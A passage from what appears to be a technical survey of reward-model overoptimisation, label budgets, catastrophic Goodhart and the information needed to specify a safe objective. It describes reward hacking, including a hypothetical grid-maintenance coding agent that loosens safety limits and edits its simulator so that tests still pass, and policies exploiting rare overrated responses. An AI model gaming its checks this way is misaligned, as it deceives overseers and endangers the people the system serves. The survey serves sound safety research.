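| 1 | 0.5 | 32 |
| 2 | 2 | 320 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4,500 |
| 4 | 8 | 150,000 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 13 million |
| 6 | 18 | 3.3 billion |

The slow growth partly reflects the unit of measurement, because each additional standard deviation corresponds to a much rarer response. One in 740 of the reference policy's responses is at least 3 standard deviations above the mean, and about one in 32,000 is at least 4 above.

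The formula doesn't include the size of the pool, so in this model a task doesn't need more labels just because it allows more possible responses. It needs more when its prompts overlap less, because the ceiling depends on p multiplied by M. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the same gain takes about a hundred times as many labels. Labels for a system that only summarises posts probably carry over between prompts better than labels for a general assistant. If so, the general assistant needs more labels, roughly in proportion to how much less its prompts overlap.

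Setting the two limits equal implies that the divergence budget should grow like log(pM), so each doubling of the labels raises the budget by only 0.69 nats. In the example, the budget is about 5.3 nats for 10,000 labels and 9.9 nats for a million. With best-of-n, these budgets correspond to drawing about 550 and 54,000 responses per prompt, respectively.

### How close a policy can get to the ceiling

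A ceiling is only informative if some method comes near it. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain can indeed grow at this rate. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking. When a prompt arrives, the policy draws as many of the suitable ranked responses as its budget allows and picks the highest. For very large M and K, the gain approaches

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(p√(2M))})

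This is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. Noisy labels don't change the growth rate, as long as errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, because each response appears in many comparisons and its share of wins averages out the noise.

The gap is much wider at practical sizes. A million labels are enough to rank about 1,400 responses completely. With p at 0.01, about 14 of them suit a given prompt, and the best of 14 is about 1.7 standard deviations above average, compared with a ceiling of 4.45. At this value of p, the proof's guarantee applies only from about 80,000 labels. A complete ranking also wastes labels. With the same million, a team could compare each of 20,000 responses with 100 others, which would give it about 200 suitable responses for a given prompt and a fairly good idea of which are best.

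The theorem is more reliable on how gains grow than on how large they will be. A team also can't calculate its budget from the formula, because nobody knows p for a real dataset.

### Testing the square-root-logarithm law

Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment on a larger scale. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they tried a range of n and recorded the highest average true reward. They also tried tilting, which gives each sampled response the weight it would have under an ideal KL penalty.

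They fitted four kinds of curve to these peaks. An R² of 1 would mean that the curve passes through every point. Some of the results were:

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
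| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The predicted curve had an R² between about 0.95 and 0.99 across all ten combinations. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, so the peak rises very slowly with the number of labels. The evidence for √(log M) over plain log M is weaker. A statistical test favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies when the labels were exact. It couldn't distinguish the two for the smallest proxy, where log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels, or for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy with noisy labels and tilting.

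The two curves are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 labels, and over that range its square root is nearly linear in log M. The choice matters more for extrapolation. Going from 300,000 labels to a billion, a roughly 3,000-fold increase, would add about as much as the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 if the square root is right, and about 1.3 times as much if plain log M is.

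Each curve had two free constants, so the experiment tested the rate of growth but not the height of the ceiling. The number of prompts rose from two to 1,000 as the number of labels grew, and more labels on the same prompts might well have helped less.

The theory unrealistically assumes that rewards are independent and normally distributed. In practice, similar responses usually have similar rewards, which is why a neural network can learn anything about responses nobody has labelled. The independence assumption rules out such learning, so real labels could in principle support larger gains than the formula allows. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores for four prompts and found that none of the distributions was quite normal. All four had a longer tail of low scores. The growth rate still seems to hold despite these departures, at least over the tested range.

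A bigger gap is that no people took part, and labels from a gold reward model don't reproduce human mistakes such as preferring a response that only looks right. Gao and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their work. The choice of simulated labeller can also affect whether overoptimisation appears. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human annotators, reproduced the overoptimisation seen with human labels only after its developers added variation among the annotators and random errors. Random errors alone seemed enough to produce some of the effect. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear decline with perfectly consistent labels. A peak measured with one labeller, human or artificial, may therefore not be in the same place with another.

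### A limit on gains is no protection against harm

The budget rule gives how far optimisation is worth taking, but not how far it can go before results get worse. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, the true reward levels off as the budget grows and never falls. This is because their proxy gives each response its expected true reward, given all the labels. A policy's average proxy score therefore equals its average true reward, so raising one can't lower the other.

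The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from something the model leaves out, and the obvious candidate is errors in what the proxy learned from its labels. Optimising a policy against such a proxy can make results worse well within the budget. For example, 5.3 nats is enough for the policy to go from giving a response once in 200 times to giving it every time. If the proxy rates that response highest, the result depends entirely on whether the response is good.

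The divergence half of the derivation also works with the signs reversed, so a policy K nats from the reference policy can have an average true reward up to σ × √(2K) lower, the same size as the largest possible gain. At 5.3 nats, the policy could be 3.26 standard deviations worse than the reference policy. With a longer tail on the bad side, as in the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues plotted, the possible loss could be larger than the possible gain.

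### Budgets for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a larger KL allowance, in nats, than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and some of that movement may not raise the reward. Suppose a response has 50 places where the reference policy is equally likely to use either of two wordings. A policy that always uses the same wording in each place has moved about 35 nats from the reference, perhaps with no change in quality.

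In an experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the average true reward under reinforcement learning stayed positive until about 200 nats and then became negative. The rule would set a budget of only about 7.6 nats for 1,000 comparisons, even if every label were relevant to every prompt. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits what a policy can gain from a given number of nats, however inefficiently training uses them. But a team that stopped reinforcement learning at 7.6 nats would probably have given up most of the improvement.

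The proxy's own score is a better scale than KL for comparing optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning gave fairly similar true rewards at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning did worse at first and reached a higher peak. They said in an online discussion of the paper that they measured optimisation by KL mostly because earlier work did.

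They also found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. At any given KL divergence, the true reward was no higher than without a penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, choosing the strength of the penalty is another way of choosing how far to optimise, and no strength will raise the peak true reward.

### Spending labels in several rounds

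Fresh labels can raise the peak. Suppose a team divides training into k rounds, collects new labels and trains a new reward model before each one, and covers an equal part of the distance d each time. If a and b stay the same and the distances simply add up, the reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues becomes

gain = d × (a − b × log(d/k))

Splitting d equally over k rounds gains b × d × log k more than a single round would. With a at 1 and b at 0.4, a single round of d = 12.2 gains nothing. Four rounds of about 3 each gain 1.7 apiece, or 6.8 in total, which is far more than any single round could achieve.

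Wolf and colleagues got less impressive results from four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. The proxies became more accurate, and the final policies no longer collapsed at high KL. But there was little improvement after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

The formula assumes that each round continues training the last round's policy, which turned out to be the worst approach. A policy that had exploited one reward model usually didn't recover under the next, and the average true reward in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero. Restarting from the reference policy each round, and training it against a reward model fitted to all the labels so far, worked better. This keeps the benefit of the new labels but discards the policy changes from earlier rounds, so the gains can't accumulate as the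 formula predicts.

Part of the benefit came from having more labels, since by the fourth round the reward model had four times as many as in the first. But reward models trained on only the latest round's labels also prevented the collapse, with no more data than in the first round. So labelling responses from a policy that had already been optimised also helped.

### Rising curves that have not turned yet

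Many teams never see a decline. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, looked for one by using 13 reward models on five tasks to choose among up to 32 responses whose correctness they could check. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct at least as often as average. The other six were all in code generation. One reward model did best on that task when choosing between 2 responses, and its choices from 32 were correct 5.9 percentage points less often. Three others, the largest with 340 billion parameters, did worse than random choice however many responses they chose from.

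This is reassuring for light use of best-of-n outside programming, but choosing among 32 responses moves a policy by only 2.5 nats. Such a test will rarely reveal a flaw that affects only the highest scores. Suppose a reward model is wrong about the 1 in 10,000 responses it scores highest. A set of 32 candidates has about a 0.3% chance of including one of these responses, and a set of 10,000 has a 63% chance. Whenever one is included, the reward model will pick it or another like it. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that no test on a limited number of candidates can rule out a decline with more.

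Gui and colleagues show that a plot of average true reward against the number of candidates in best-of-n sampling can't have more peaks and troughs than a plot of average true reward against the reward model's ranking. For methods like best-of-n, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, there is at most one peak, and gives an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the point where more optimisation stops helping. If there is a single peak, a team can stop adding candidates as soon as an extra one no longer improves average true reward.

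To use either result, a team needs true rewards for some of the responses the reward model ranks highest, so finding the peak also requires labels. Gui and colleagues tried this by checking correctness on half the prompts, limiting the number of candidates wherever the top-ranked responses were worse than average, and measuring the effect on the other half. In the six bad cases, the limit raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with always choosing among 32 candidates. Across all 65 cases, it raised the share by less than one point. A reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as the special test at predicting which cases would benefit, so with only 32 candidates a team could have found most of the bad cases without the test.

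## The information needed to specify a safe objective

The policies in the overoptimisation experiments stayed fairly close to a reference policy. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that has no such constraint, knows how the world works and does whatever maximises its proxy reward. They prove that, under their assumptions, this agent will on average do worse than an untrained one unless the proxy contains a huge amount of information about the true reward. Here, a task is complex if a capable agent could bring about a vast range of outcomes and nobody can tell in advance which will be possible.

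### A fixed reward and a fully informed agent

The true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1, where an outcome is everything the agent will observe. The value doesn't depend on how the agent brought the outcome about, so the objective is called consequentialist. The theorem doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating what a person would do.

The designers give the agent information about the true reward, perhaps as labels, code or written principles. The agent turns this into a fixed proxy reward. It then learns the exact probability of each outcome under each policy and follows the policy with the highest average proxy reward.

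The theorem also makes two assumptions about what people want. First, the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. Second, the true reward is unrelated to what the environment makes possible.

### Where catastrophe begins

Catastrophe is defined relative to an agent that knows nothing about the environment or people's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The best average true reward such an agent can get is roughly the value of the world before the agent is deployed.

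Alternatively, the agent might have a perfect model of the environment but maximise an arbitrary reward, such as the output of an untrained reward model. A superintelligent robot would then rearrange the world into whatever the reward model scored highly. Most such arrangements are worthless to people, so this is much worse than a robot lying on the floor.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, which can be anywhere from just above the arbitrary optimiser's level up to the ignorant agent's. At the highest threshold, performance even slightly worse than the ignorant agent's counts as catastrophic.

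One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensors, so the agent loosens the safety limits, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. This reduces outages but creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent taking random actions would be unlikely to cause one, because it would struggle even to get a code change accepted. The designers could fix this loophole once they noticed it, but there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

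### The bound and the contingency plan

If the agent's average true reward is at least the threshold t, then

bits about the true reward ≥ (1 / attainability) × D(t, b)

D(t, b) = t × log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))

D is the KL divergence, now in bits, between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities t and b. The baseline b is the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. The left-hand side is the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward. If the designers send all their information in a message of fixed length, the message needs at least this many bits.

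An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments that might be real. The bound uses the most attainable outcome.

Attainability matters because any single good outcome may turn out to be impossible. The designers therefore need, in effect, to give the agent a list of good outcomes to work through until it reaches one it can bring about. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the agent will go through about a million on average.

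The same inequality applies to a chatbot that has to reach a given average reward on a million equally common prompts. An outcome is a prompt and a response. The user picks the prompt, so each outcome's attainability is one in a million, and the contingency plan is a good response to each prompt. The number of possible 48-token texts, 10^225, isn't in the formula. With only one prompt, the chatbot could produce any of those texts with certainty, so attainability would be 1 and the bound would be a few bits. A large outcome space therefore raises the bound only if it lowers the attainability of each outcome.

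### A toy case

Marklund and colleagues explain the proof with a toy problem, shown here with illustrative numbers. There are infinitely many outcomes. Each has a 1% chance of being safe, which gives a reward of 1, and otherwise has a reward of 0. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Every policy leads to one attainable outcome, and 90% of policies lead to safe ones. An agent that picks a policy at random is therefore safe 90% of the time, while one that maximises an arbitrary reward is safe 1% of the time. The threshold is 0.5.

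Suppose we divide the outcomes at random into a million groups, then pick one group at random to be the attainable outcomes. Each outcome still has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, so this is the same problem. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. Since the designers don't know which group will be picked, the outcome with the highest proxy reward in each group has to be safe for at least half of the groups.

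Without any information, the top outcome in a group is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least D(0.5, 0.01), or about 2.3 bits. The groups' rewards are independent, so information about one group doesn't help with the others, and a million groups take at least 2.3 million bits. The designers can't save bits by concentrating on some groups, because D grows faster as the target probability rises.

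The bound is reasonably tight in this case. The designers could number the outcomes in each group and send the position of the first safe one, which takes about 8 bits on average. Doing this for half the groups would take about 4 million bits.

### From bits to labels

A comparison between two responses has two possible answers, so a label carries at most one bit. If labels are the only source of information about the true reward, a team needs at least as many labels as the bound has bits. These are the figures for a threshold of 0.5:

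| Attainability | Bits if the baseline is 0.01 | Bits if the baseline is 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 | 9,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million | 9 million |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion | 9 billion |

Making the baseline 10,000 times lower only about quadruples the number of bits needed, while the number of bits is directly proportional to attainability. The argument that a safe objective would take an impractical number of labels therefore depends almost entirely on attainability.

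Real labels carry less than one bit each. The labellers in the summarisation project disagreed with the researchers 23% of the time. If 23% of answers are wrong at random, a label carries at most 0.22 bits, so 2.3 million bits would require at least 10.5 million labels. That is fewer than the 15 million pairs of forum answers used to train WorldPM. Collecting 2.3 billion bits at the summarisation project's pace would take tens of millions of hours, even if every label carried a full bit.

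Marklund and colleagues don't measure attainability for any real task. For a coding agent, they suggest that writing out one outcome might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. Multiplying these figures would overstate the bound, because in their analysis D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, not the number needed to describe it in full. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, picking one out takes about 7 bits, however long its full description is. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare.

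### Generalising between similar outcomes

When rewards are independent, the agent is in much the same position as the cleaning robot whose owner might want any set of plans. Marklund and colleagues relax the independence assumption by dividing the outcomes into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and different groups have independent rewards, so a single fact about a group can determine the reward of every outcome in it. The bound has the same form, but attainability now means the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in the group.

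They argue that this helps little because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. In the extreme case, a deterministic environment makes either every outcome in a group attainable or none of them. The group is then no more attainable than any one of its members, and the number of bits doesn't fall at all.

A lot depends on that extreme case. Suppose instead that each outcome in a group has its own independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable:

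| Outcomes per group | Chance that at least one is attainable | Bits (threshold 0.5, baseline 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 2.3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,300 |
| 1 million | 63% | 3.7 |

The truth is presumably between these two cases, but the coding agent seems closer to the second. An exact sequence of prompts and logs is hard to bring about largely because of details nobody cares about, such as timestamps and how users word their requests. If one sequence can't occur, another that is just as good usually can. The extreme case is more plausible when a whole class of good outcomes depends on something unforeseen, such as whether a new technology works.

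The bound also becomes trivial if the agent can reach at least one outcome, or one group of outcomes, in every environment. Shutting down without having changed anything is an obvious candidate. An agent rewarded only for that would be useless but safe, provided the reward could distinguish a real shutdown from faked logs.

### Pointing a model at aims it already understands

The most common reply to arguments of this kind is that a language model has already learned a great deal from human writing about what people want. Its designers then only have to indicate which of the concepts it has learned should be its goal, which takes about 20 bits if there are a million candidates.

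According to this reply, rewards are not independent across outcomes. If they were, human wishes would have no pattern for a model to learn, and no short description could specify them. The true reward is also, on this view, related to what the environment makes possible, because people are part of the environment and have shaped it to suit themselves. For example, a model that learns what hospitals do also learns that people want to be well.

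Even if human aims take billions of bits to specify, labels needn't supply them all. The bits in the theorem can come from any source, including pretraining text, which is plentiful. Thirty trillion tokens, at up to 16 bits each, come to nearly 500 trillion bits. If only one part in 100,000 of that were about what people want, it would still exceed 2.3 billion bits.

To estimate how much information it takes to adapt a pretrained language model to a task, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, looked for the shortest program that makes the model do well at it. The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or changes to the model's weights, but not the model itself or standard software libraries. They tested grade-school maths, translation and instruction following on models with 3 to 32 billion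 parameters. For some of these tasks, 151 kilobytes, or about 1.2 million bits, was enough for strong performance.

These are upper limits, since a shorter program may exist. But the shortest programs worked on models that had already been through post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and their length doesn't include the information that post-training had put into the weights. Getting the best performance out of a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure average scores on fixed tasks, so their results don't show how many bits would make a goal safe to maximise.

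A goal can be almost right and still be dangerous to maximise. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues prove this in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) without assuming independent rewards. One of their examples is a railway junction with two switches, which gives four possible states. People value the states at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A proxy that gives the crash a 1 but matches the other values is correct on three of the four states, yet an agent that maximises it will crash the trains. With 20 switches there are about a million states, so a proxy could be wrong on only about one state in a million and still lead to a crash.

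Cross and colleagues show that when outcomes vary continuously, such a proxy can exist at any accuracy short of perfection. Their proxy overrates the worst outcome and very little else, much like the reward model that overrated bomb instructions in one rare style. They say that it isn't a natural proxy and that they haven't shown training is likely to produce one like it. The "few bits" reply is partly a claim about what is likely, so their result doesn't refute it.

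Their most relevant case for that reply is an agent that cares about everything people care about but weighs it differently. A restaurant's agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it puts too much weight on the number of meals, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Correcting the weights wouldn't take much information, since setting the relative weights of a hundred such qualities to 10 bits each takes about 1,000 bits. It is harder to keep the model's measure of each quality accurate while the agent tries to maximise it, and the restaurant example assumes that this has already been done.

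### Agents with limited optimisation

Almost any proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law for an agent that starts from a random mixture of the best uninformed policies and incurs a KL penalty for moving away from it. For any positive number of bits, there is a proxy carrying at most that many bits that lets the agent do better than the uninformed policies at some level of optimisation. The result requires only that some of the starting policies are sometimes truly better than others.

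The proof uses a proxy equal to a small fraction of the true reward plus random noise, so policies with a high true reward have slightly higher proxy rewards on average. As the agent begins to favour high proxy rewards, its average true reward rises at a rate proportional to the variance in true reward among the starting policies.

The gain can be very small. Suppose the policies' true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the proxy is a hundredth of the true reward plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Moving the agent 0.5 nats from the starting mixture then raises its average true reward by 0.0001. The theorem also doesn't show how far a given proxy can be optimized before results get worse. When the policy's divergence is limited, the square-root-log law is a better guide to how much improvement a given number of labels can support.

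Cross and colleagues also favour limiting optimisation and suggest quantilisers as one way to do it. A quantiliser picks at random from, say, the top 1% of actions instead of taking the best one. No action can then become more than 100 times as likely as it was before, so a very rare disaster stays rare.

Many current systems may fall outside the theorem. Developers often stop reinforcement learning early and deploy the model with its weights frozen, so it isn't explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues accept this, but note the worry that such a model might still behave as if it were pursuing a goal. They leave open the question of when frozen models are safe.

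### Learning preferences during deployment

The contingency plan is necessary because the designers must finish specifying the reward before the agent finds out what is possible. The theorem does not apply if the agent can keep learning what people want after that.

In the toy case, once the agent knows which of the million groups is attainable, it can ask about that group alone, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3. If people can only say whether a particular outcome is safe, the agent still has to ask about only 69 outcomes for an even chance of finding a safe one.

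Marklund and colleagues recommend this approach and mention several forms of it. People can comment on what they see the agent do, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, or it can learn about preferences directly from the environment. They haven't proved that any of these prevents catastrophe. Some mistakes are irreversible, so people would have to judge an outcome before it happened, using a description that might come from the agent. For example, the managers of the electricity grid would approve "fewer outages next year" if the description left out the safety limits.

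### Agreement on many objectives

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) also arrives at large numbers, but by analyzing how much people and AI systems have to communicate before they agree. The model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective depends on which of D possible states the world is in. The agents start with different beliefs about the state, then exchange messages and update those beliefs. They agree once, with high probability, every pair's expected scores on every objective are within ε of each other.

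The bounds below omit constant factors. In them, ν measures how far the agents' starting beliefs are from a shared set of beliefs (a common prior), and δ is the allowed chance of failure.

| Kind of communication | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| Any method | at least M × N² × log(1/ε) bits |
| Methods that first establish a common prior in a particular way, with each bit having a limited effect on beliefs | at least M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
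| A method that Nayebi constructs | at most M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷/(ε² × δ²) messages |

The first bound is about 130 bits for one person and one AI system with five objectives and ε = 0.01. With 100 agents, it rises to about 330,000 bits because every pair has to agree.

The number of states matters much more. If an objective depends on 30 yes-or-no details, there are about a billion states. Even for one person and one AI system, the second bound is about 2.1 billion bits when ν is 0.1, but it falls to about 22,000 bits when ν is one in a million. This gives some support to the idea of pointing a model at aims it already understands, since a model that starts with nearly the same beliefs as people has far less to learn from them.

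The lower bounds are for the hardest objectives and beliefs, so a particular task may need much less communication. In other ways the assumptions are optimistic, since the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and receive every message. Nayebi argues that agreement will be at least as hard for real people and AI systems. However, all the agents can work out the same objective's score in any given state, and they disagree only about which state is likely. An AI system could agree with people about every score and still pursue something else. The bounds therefore don't give the number of labels needed to train a policy.

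Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power, which learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. If two agents disagree only about an event with probability ν, they need about 1/ν samples to discover this. In Nayebi's worst case, ν shrinks exponentially with the number of states, so 100 states could take around 10^43 samples. Another calculation gives about 10^(19 trillion) steps for two agents to agree loosely on one objective. That figure is an upper limit for one very demanding method, so it doesn't show that agreement has to take so long.

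Nayebi concludes from the sampling result that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces. The proof shows that agents can miss rare, dangerous states, but it doesn't include a policy that seeks those states out. The conclusion therefore also depends on optimisation finding the states that sampling missed.

Nayebi (2025), an earlier version of the same work, lists conditions that make agreement easier, including a small number of states, beliefs that are quick to sample, limits on how well agents can hide their intentions, and a common prior, which models trained on human data may come close to having. The final version recommends choosing a few objectives that people can agree on and concentrating on the states that matter most for safety. With one objective, 1,000 critical states and ν still at 0.1, the bound for one person and one AI system falls from 2.1 billion bits to about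 430. This reduction requires people to know in advance which 1,000 states are critical.

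## When an imperfect reward costs little and when it costs a great deal

Two reward models can be equally accurate on labelled data and still do very different amounts of damage. If the errors are modest and random, training is less efficient, but the true reward keeps rising. If the reward model omits something people care about, the same training can leave them worse off than before. A more complex task here usually means one with more separate qualities to get right, any of which the reward can omit.

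### Noise that only slows progress

Suppose each response's proxy reward is its true reward plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed. When a response scores well above average, part of the excess is real and part is luck. On average, the real share is

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the true reward and the reward model's error have equal variance, on average half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward. For example, if both standard deviations are 1 and the reward model picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses, that response scores on average 4.6 above the mean, and its true reward is 2.3 above the mean. A reward model without errors would have picked a response with a true reward 3.2 above the mean. Noise as large as the signal therefore reduces the possible gain by less than a third.

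More optimisation never makes things worse in this case. Because the score is a sum, the factor e^(score/β) by which the best KL-penalised policy multiplies each response's probability splits in two:

e^(true reward/β) × e^(noise/β)

The noise is independent of the true reward, so the second factor has the same average for good and bad responses and drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The policy therefore gets exactly the same average true reward as it would with an error-free reward model at the same β, and lowering β always raises that average. But the noise also moves the policy further from the reference policy. If the noise and the true reward have equal variances, a given gain in true reward takes twice as many nats of KL divergence.

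Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true reward and has light tails, meaning very large errors are extremely rare, the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens, unless something else caps the reward.

More labels reduce this kind of error. If the noise comes entirely from having too few labels, its variance is inversely proportional to their number. Four times as many labels would then increase the real share from 50% to 80%, and the gain from choosing among 1,000 responses from 2.3 to 2.9. A hundred times as many would increase the gain to 3.2, so the first fourfold increase provides most of the benefit.

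### Rare but enormous errors

The argument above fails if e^(noise/β) has no finite average. That happens when the noise has heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Changes in share prices are a familiar example of heavy tails.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, for any t above 1. A policy could behave like the reference policy nearly all the time, but give responses with errors above t with probability 10/t. Its average proxy reward would rise by about 15, whatever the value of t:

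| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence, in nats | Largest possible gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 0.07 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 0.008 |

The last column is in standard deviations and uses the σ × √(2K) limit for normally distributed true rewards. If the errors are independent of the true reward, the actual gain is zero, because the policy selects responses only for their errors. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 15 would take at least 112 nats.

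This works because, as t rises, the policy uses the overrated responses less often, but their larger errors keep the proxy reward high. The KL divergence is roughly the frequency of those responses multiplied by the logarithm of how many times more common they have become. The frequency falls like 1/t, and with heavy-tailed errors the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero. A KL penalty therefore can't stop the policy from exploiting these errors to reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward.

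Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. "Catastrophic" here means only that the gains vanish. They prove a similar result for a policy that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have sufficiently heavier tails than it does, the average true reward returns to its starting level as the threshold rises.

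The theorem about the KL penalty shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think training under a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, which might still raise the true reward. They are more pessimistic about training with a cap on KL divergence, because once the proxy reward is large, a policy at the cap gains more proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary responses good.

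Putting upper and lower limits on the reward avoids the problem but can introduce other errors. For example, a share-trading agent whose reward is cut off at a fixed level can receive the same reward for losing a million pounds in a day as for losing a billion.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 short responses from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to interpret because of one outlier, but they were also consistent with light tails.

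Random sampling rarely finds extreme rewards, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only 1.9 above the average response, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the chat model and would raise the average proxy reward by about 0.02.

This is reassuring but not conclusive. A sample of 16,000 responses contains little information about errors that occur once in a million, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The experiment also measured the tails of the scores rather than of the errors, although light-tailed scores would be unusual if the errors were heavy-tailed.

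Overoptimisation shouldn't occur if errors are both light-tailed and independent of the true reward, yet experiments with gold reward models show clear declines. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent.

Even a slight dependence between the reward model's errors and the true reward can cause a decline. Suppose a tenth of responses are excellent, with a true reward of 3, and the rest are ordinary, with a true reward of 0. The reward model scores the excellent ones exactly, but its errors on the ordinary ones are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The average true reward starts at 0.3. Keeping only the responses that score at least 3 raises it to about 1.9. Raising the cutoff to 4 lowers it to 0, because the only responses left are ordinary ones that the model overrated.

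Four times as many labels might halve these errors. Keeping only responses that score at least 3 would then give an average actual quality of nearly 3, but the very highest scores would still all belong to ordinary responses, so quality would still decline, though at a higher cutoff.

### Qualities the reward leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study rewards that leave out some of what people value. In their model, the world has several attributes and people always prefer more of each, but the proxy reward depends on only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value.

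They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase its proxy reward, so optimisation would not have settled.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but well-being is extremely hard to measure. Here is a version with only revenue and well-being, which people value equally. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the two can add up to at most 100, and neither can go below 0. The designers reward revenue alone:

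| Revenue | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 9.9 | 1.4 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The first three units of revenue lower well-being by only 1.1 units, so people gain. The last tenth of a unit lowers it by 1.4. By the end, the total is lower than when the system started, even though revenue is five times as high.

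In this example, well-being can't fall below 0, which limits the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as you like if two conditions hold. The minimum of some omitted attribute must be low enough, and changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. The second condition typically holds when each additional unit of an attribute is worth less than the last, relative to the resources it uses. When it holds, it doesn't matter which attributes the designers include, as long as they leave at least one out. In the original example with four attributes, rewarding any two eventually leaves people worse off than at the start.

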